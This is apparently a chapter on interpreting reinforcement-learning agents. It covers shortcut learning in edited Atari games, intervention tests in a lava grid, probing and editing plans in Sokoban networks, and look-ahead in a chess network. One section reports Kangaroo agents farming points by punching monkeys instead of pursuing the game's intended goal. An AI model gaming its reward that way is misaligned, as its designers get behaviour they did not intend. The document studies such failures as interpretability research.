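In Pong, editing the game exposed a shortcut that the maps had made look like good play. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary image-based agents that averaged 16.4 points. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, and random play gets about −20.7. The agents' importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. That is what we would hope to see from an agent that tracks the ball, positions its own paddle and aims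 past the opponent. (The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues had shown a different pattern, with little besides its own paddle highlighted before a shot.)

The researchers then made the opponent invisible. The opponent still played as before, and the agent could still see the ball and its own paddle, which is all it needs to return a shot. But the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

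The opponent follows the ball, as in the custom Pong game of Beylier and colleagues, here with a small delay, so its paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

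A simple model shows why normal play can't reveal the shortcut. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the height

t = w × b + (1 − w) × e,

where b is the height of the ball, e the height of the opponent and w the agent's reliance on the ball. In normal play e is almost equal to b, so t is close to b whatever w is. An agent with w = 0.9 and one with w = 0.1 would play almost identically.

Now suppose the opponent stops at height 60 and the ball arrives at height 120. The agent with w = 0.9 moves to 114 and returns the ball, because its 16-pixel paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. The agent with w = 0.1 moves to 66 and misses by a wide margin.

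The maps correctly highlighted the opponent, because the agent did use it, but they could not show what the agent used it for. The opponent would be bright whether the agent was aiming past it or using it to locate the ball. A map that measured influence precisely might give some sign of a low w, but a viewer who expects the agent to watch its opponent would have no reason to be suspicious.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with a different kind of agent. It takes a list of objects, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses its action with a decision tree that people can read. In one situation the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This agent also played far worse when the opponent was hidden. The researchers then removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The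 new agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden, so the task doesn't require seeing the opponent.

Normal Pong never shows an empty left side, so an agent might fail when the opponent is hidden simply because the picture looks strange. Under the classes above, hiding the opponent is closer to a distortion than to a change in the game. Another version of Pong avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible and stopping it after it returns the ball. Each object then looks normal, but the agent can no longer infer the ball's height from the opponent's. Both versions come from *HackAtari* (2024), a framework with 50 variations on 16 Atari games.

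In 2025, members of the same research group ran six kinds of image-based agent on the version in which the opponent stops. The scores of five collapsed. For example, an agent trained with PPO fell from 18 points to −15, and one trained with DQN fell from 19 to −15. The sixth, trained with IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. This is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the test with the invisible opponent, and also shows that not every agent learns it.

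### Agents that fail at easier games

The Pong test was part of a larger comparison across 17 games, with up to four changes to each. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier or to alter only its appearance. The agents had trained on the normal games and got no further practice. Each score is the interquartile mean of 30 games, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

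To check that the changes were harmless, the researchers also recruited people to play 15 of the games, each with one change. After excluding some participants, they had results from 128, or eight or nine per game. The table compares these people with the agent trained by PPO.

| Game and change | PPO, normal | PPO, changed | People, normal | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
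| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 18 | 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in easier positions | 301 | 9 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Raw scores can mislead, because a change may also alter how many points are available. The researchers therefore calculated a performance change that takes random play into account:

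PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score in the normal game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the changed game. In Pong, random play gets −20.6 in both versions. The PPO agent's lead over random play shrinks from 38.6 to 5.6 points, so PC is −33 / 38.6, or about −85 per cent. For people, PC is about +55 per cent.

People always played the normal game first, so some of their improvement comes from practice. With so few players per game, their average scores are imprecise. In Frostbite, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the changed game runs from 1,369 to 15,306. A few of the changes did not make the game easier, and people's average score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 997 to 674. But none of this explains why an agent that scores 13,525 in Kangaroo scores zero once the dangers are gone.

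Delfosse and colleagues had already found a likely reason for that collapse. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total. Agents learn to stay there and punch, so when the monkeys are gone they know no other way to score. A map that highlighted the monkeys would look like evidence of healthy caution, although the agent treats them as a source of points.

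The failures in this comparison therefore have different causes. Only those in Boxing and Pong are mistakes about what is in the scene. In Boxing, the agent depends on its character's colour, and in Pong it depends on an object that normally moves with the ball. In Kangaroo, it probably pursued the reward it was given, which didn't match what the game's designers wanted.

The agents also coped with some changes. When all the bricks in Breakout turned red, the PPO agent kept its score (391 before, 413 after), and so did the DQN agent (123 before, 144 after). In an earlier brick-recolouring test by Beylier and colleagues, however, DQN agents lost nearly all their reward. Red may be a mild change because some bricks are already red in the normal game, so an agent that copes with red may still fail with another colour.

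### Do object-based agents avoid shortcuts?

An agent that receives objects instead of raw pixels might be harder to fool. The 2025 comparison included several such agents. One received a mask showing only where objects are, and another received a list of each object's type, position and size. Both learned with PPO.

| Game and change | Mask, normal → changed | List, normal → changed |
|---|---|---|
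| Boxing, player coloured red | 96 → 96 | 87 → 87 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 259 → 256 | 38 → 38 |
| River Raid, new colours | 7,958 → 7,850 | 2,175 → 2,175 |
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → 12 | 19 → −20 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 33 → 0 | 31 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in easier positions | 290 → 4 | 2,821 → 60 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 732 → 0 | 293 → 0 |

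New colours barely affected these agents, while the image-based PPO agent's score in River Raid fell from 16,186 to 368. The first result follows from the design, because neither the mask nor the list contains colour, so the agents could not have learned to depend on it.

The changes to how objects move or where they are hurt performance much more. The agent with the list gets the ball's exact position in Pong and still scores almost as badly as random play when the opponent stops. An agent may ignore accurate information about one object if another object was always just as useful in training. Removing that other object from the input helps. The readable agent that never receives the opponent's position scored 16 in normal Pong and 17 when the opponent stopped.

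The Conscious Planning agent also works with objects, so the same caution applies. Its encoder receives codes for the contents of each cell, so changing how lava looks would not affect its input. But the agent could still learn to follow a harmless object that always lay beside the safe route in training, like the blue tile in the earlier example.

### What these tests need

The agents in these Atari experiments convert the current frames, or the objects in them, into an action or an estimate of its value, without planning with a learned model. The results are therefore evidence of how agents can fail and how maps can mislead, but not of how often planners with a selector take such shortcuts.

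The method also needs a game that researchers can edit. *HackAtari* edits the running game's memory, so removing the monkeys in Kangaroo is fairly easy but moving the ladders is impossible, because the game doesn't store their positions there. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can change the rules in the source code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and again found that most changes lowered scores, including changes that made the games simpler.

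A rewritten game is not identical to the original, and even tiny differences in timing can disrupt an agent's play. Researchers therefore have to retrain an agent from the original game before testing it in the new version. This is now much less of an obstacle, because training for 100 million steps takes under an hour on a single graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues list planning as future work for their games.

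Atrey and colleagues also warn that some changes don't make a meaningful test because they alter the goal or the best way to play. If the best strategy is different in the new game, an agent that sticks to the old one has failed to adapt, but it may still have understood the original game. They expect their method to work poorly when researchers repeatedly change a game while an agent with a memory is playing, since the agent may still be reacting to earlier changes.

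### Moving one lava cell

The lava grid meets these requirements. The simulator can put lava in any cell, and the Conscious Planning agent has no memory of earlier frames that could complicate the results. Unlike the Atari agents, it also predicts the outcome of each action it considers. Zhao and colleagues changed the grid in their experiments, but they compared success rates across whole sets of new layouts. To learn what the agent does with one lava cell, a researcher would have to move that cell and record the selected set, the predicted outcome and the chosen action separately.

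Start with a grid in which the agent faces lava. Make a copy and swap the lava cell with a floor cell somewhere else. If each of N eligible cells holds lava with probability 0.35, a layout with n lava cells has a probability of

0.35ⁿ × 0.65ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

The swap doesn't change n, so the two layouts are equally likely. (If the generator only accepts layouts with a safe route, the researcher should check that both have one.) The agent can't be reacting to an unusual amount of lava, as it might in a removal test that empties most of the grid.

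The researcher then records three things in both grids:

- **Selection:** all cells with a non-zero weight when the agent considers "forward", across every query and head.
- **Predicted outcome:** the predicted reward for "forward" and the probability that the episode ends.
- **Chosen action:** what the agent does after the full search.

The search picks branches at random in unfamiliar layouts, so the chosen action can vary between runs on the same grid. It is better to run the search many times on each grid and compare how often it chooses each action. With 100 runs per grid, the standard error of the difference in an action's frequency is at most about 7 percentage points. Using the same random seed for both grids doesn't remove the variation, because the search adds no new branches when the model predicts that a step ends the episode, so the two searches soon choose from different lists.

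Moving lava from other places provides useful comparisons. The researcher can calculate the best action exactly from the rules of the game, and so knows in advance what a good agent should do:

| Where the lava was | Predicted ending for "forward" | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Directly ahead | Should change from likely to unlikely | Should change if "forward" is now best |
| Three cells ahead, creating a dead end | Should stay the same | Should change |
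| In a corner away from any useful route | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |

In the second row, the action should change even though nothing about the next step does. The selection map for "forward" could correctly stay the same, because the value estimator is supposed to account for distant lava. The Amidar maps also stayed the same while play changed, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether those maps should have changed.

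For lava directly ahead, the possible results have different meanings:

| Lava selected? | Predicted ending changes? | Action changes? | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses the lava, and the choice may depend on its prediction |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model uses the lava, but another action was better anyway or the choice ignores the prediction |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model selects the lava without using it, and the value estimator changes the action |
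| Yes | No | No | The agent selects the lava but uses it for neither purpose |
| No | No | Yes | The value estimator responds to lava that the selector misses |
| No | No | No | The agent overlooks the lava |

If moving the lava changes the prediction even though the lava was never selected, the researcher should look for another way the move could have affected the prediction. The lava may have affected the keys and so changed the weights of other cells, or the selector may have picked the cell that the lava moved to. The swap changes two cells, so the destination should be one that the selector rarely picks.

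The selection map is the same in the first four rows and highlights the lava each time. Only the other two records show whether the model uses the lava and whether the move changes how the agent acts.

Even the first row doesn't show why the action changed, because the value estimator's input also includes the lava's new position. The researcher can repeat the test with planning switched off, so the agent acts on its Q-values alone. Suppose that, with planning on, the agent steps forward in 2 per cent of runs before the lava moves and 91 per cent afterwards. If it also changes from turning to stepping forward with planning off, the value estimator alone can explain the change. If it keeps turning with planning off, the change depends on planning, most likely on the prediction about the lava.

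## Reading and editing the plan inside the network

Moving a lava cell shows how an agent responds to the lava, but not what it was planning to do. In the Conscious Planning agent, researchers can look up the simulated paths because the search is a separate part of the program. Many agents have no such part, so if they plan at all, the plan must be in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action. Researchers have tried to read plans from the activations and then to change them.

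### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a stated fact from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the agent, record its activations g, and label each record with the true answer, such as "up" if the agent later pushes a box up from that square. Training gives each possible answer k a vector wₖ. The probe computes a score for each answer,

lₖ = wₖ · g,

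and picks the answer with the highest score. The agent's own network doesn't change.

Suppose a square has only two activations, g = (1, 2), and the probe has learned the vectors (2, −1) for "up" and (0, 1) for "right". The score is 0 for "up" and 2 for "right", so the probe predicts "right".

A probe could do well because it computes the answer itself, or because the answer is obvious from the scene. Researchers guard against both problems by keeping the probe small and by training the same kind of probe on the raw observation. Some also train it on a network with random weights.

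### Future moves in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. The agent is model-free, which means it wasn't built with a component for predicting the next state. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the eight-by-eight grid. The network updates these activations in three rounds, called ticks, before each move.

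Bush and colleagues probed two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode. "Never" is the right answer for most squares, so they scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers, rather than by accuracy. These averages follow from their published scores for each answer:

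| Probe's input | Agent, one square | Agent, 3 × 3 squares | Box, one square | Box, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is weak because a single floor square doesn't show where the boxes are. But a one-square probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level, so the network must have brought information from the rest of the grid to that square. Widening the input to nine squares doubled the baseline and added at most 0.08 to the other scores, which suggests that the network stores most of what it represents about a square's future at that square.

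Probe results can also be evidence against a hypothesis. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores a list of timed actions, such as "left in three steps". Probes on all of a layer's activations predicted these actions only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The agent therefore doesn't seem to store its plan this way, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

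### Two boxes for one target

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the grid. These arrows usually form paths from boxes to targets. In one episode, the arrows at the first three ticks lead both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, which is the only target the upper-left box can reach. Over the next two ticks, the lower-left box's path shifts to a target at the top. Bush and colleagues write that the agent "appears to realize" the conflict.

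They show five episodes in which the agent first assigns two boxes to one target and then revises, all on levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. The pictures alone show that the decoded paths conflicted at one tick and not at a later one, so the network doesn't always settle on a consistent plan at once. We can't conclude from them that the conflict caused the revision, that revisions are common, or that the agent acts on the arrows. The pictures have the same sampling problem as the three published selection maps.

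Another set of pictures shows five episodes in which Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through to open a shorter route for a box. The arrows switched to the new route in three episodes but stayed on the old, longer one in the other two.

An arrow, unlike a highlighted cell, is a prediction that researchers can score. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks to compute. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both facts and in all three layers, meaning that the arrows matched the agent's later behavior more closely. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the plans got better, but a bad plan would score just as well if the agent carried it out.

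A separate test gives better evidence that the extra time improves the plan. In the test's levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that works backwards from the end of the corridor and needs more ticks to cover more squares.

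### Changing the plan

To edit the plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector to the activations of a square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

This raises the score for answer k by wₖ · wₖ. In the earlier example, adding the vector for "up" turns (1, 2) into (3, 1). The scores become 5 for "up" and 1 for "right", so the probe now reads "up". That new reading follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence about the agent, so the test is whether the agent then behaves differently.

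The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Each set consists of 25 designs, each in eight mirrored or rotated versions. Without edits, the agent chooses the short option. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

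| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never had the same effect. For the agent's path, the success of random vectors varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some arbitrary disturbances evidently also drive the agent off the short path. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Much of the effect on the agent's path therefore comes from blocking one option.

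Edits could also improve the agent's play. The agent failed another 200 corridor levels when it had no extra time, but it solved many of them once the researchers edited its plan for one or two squares. However, edits did not always work best in the layer where the probe was most accurate. In layer 2, where the box probe is most accurate, editing only the box's direction worked no better than adding random vectors. In a nine-layer version of the agent, box edits worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, where the probe was more accurate.

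### Readable facts with little effect

A probe can read information that the agent never uses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a network of the same design on harder levels. They edited the activations of one relevant square and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. In the best case for box directions, an edit counts as successful if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously jamming a box.

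| Fact | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe comes closest to a selection map because it picks out a single object. It identified the next box fairly well, but editing the network's representation of that box rarely changed what the agent did. A picture of the probe's output would still look like convincing evidence that the agent had selected the box.

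A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent ignores the fact, though, because the activations of the other squares still contain the old plan and may override the change. This may be one reason Bush and colleagues had much more success editing the agent's path. They edited whole routes at every step, in levels with two clear options.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed how to read the plan without probes. The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's channels, where a channel is one of a layer's 32 activations taken across the whole grid. In 59 of them, high values mark future paths. For example, one channel has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

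Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

Editing the channels directly worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for boxes and 53.2 per cent for the agent's path. Editing with the probes worked, at best, in 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also give weight to channels that merely vary along with the path. The gap for boxes is only about four points, so this criticism applies mainly to the agent's path. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the path channels affect the agent's next action only when it isn't pushing a box, which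 helps explain why both methods had weak results for the path.

Some of the network's weights build a plan by extending paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from their pictures. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the weights between two competing directions, both paths stayed active.

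This explains a change of plan more simply than saying that the agent realises something. But the worked example has one box and two equally good paths, so it doesn't show how the network decides between two boxes heading for one target. The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained from different random seeds.

### A correct plan and a wrong move in chess

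Even a plan that the network uses may not determine its move. The evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network plays well without a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the network puzzles and replaced its activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activations at the square where the solution's third move lands (the player's second move, after the opponent's reply) made the network's choice of first move unusually worse.

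In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found similar signs for the fifth and seventh moves, though their strength depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. Probes also detected information about the opponent's replies that didn't show up clearly when activations were replaced.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but the network ended up choosing another. Probes could still read the third move of the solution with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for puzzles the network solved. The look-ahead was also active, since cutting one attention link that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square made the correct move less likely. In 61.6 per cent of the puzzles, this had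 a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links of the same attention head.

Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the late layers increasingly favour safe moves. When they edited the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the plan. That is probably part of the explanation, but in a separate set of puzzles, the same edit also let the network solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. The edit may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice.

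Either way, researchers can't assume that the network will play a correct move they find at an intermediate layer.

### Choosing which facts to probe

The Sokoban probes show which box the agent is likely to push and where, and the edits show that the agent often acts on this information. But the researchers had to think of these facts before they could train probes for them. Without a probe for the blue tile, researchers would not notice that the agent in the earlier example follows it.

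Du and Chung (2026), the second of whom also co-wrote the Sokoban study, found in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that choosing which facts to probe for is difficult. They gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues. Their own system recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings. It did better at probing than at editing, and missed the finding that the network searches from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent of the findings, apparently because they early on chose unsuitable facts to probe for.

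Alternatively, an algorithm can find patterns first, and researchers can name them afterwards. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke Leela's calculations into learned patterns called features, only a few of which are active on any one square. They named each feature by looking at the squares where it was strongest, then tested the name with a rule. They named one feature "target square" because it marks where the network's preferred move would land. The name was correct in 99.2 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active on 78.7 per cent of target squares. For a feature marking checks that force the loss of a queen or rook, the figures were only 71.5 and 11.6 per cent. People still have to interpret the features, and a name may describe only part of what a feature does.

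In the Conscious Planning agent, it is easier to choose which fact to test, because the open question is whether the model uses the lava it selects. A researcher could train a probe to read from the slots whether the cell ahead holds lava, then edit the slots so that the probe reads "floor", leaving the observed grid unchanged. If the predicted probability that the episode ends fell sharply, and random edits of the same size had no such effect, the model would be using the slots' information about the lava.
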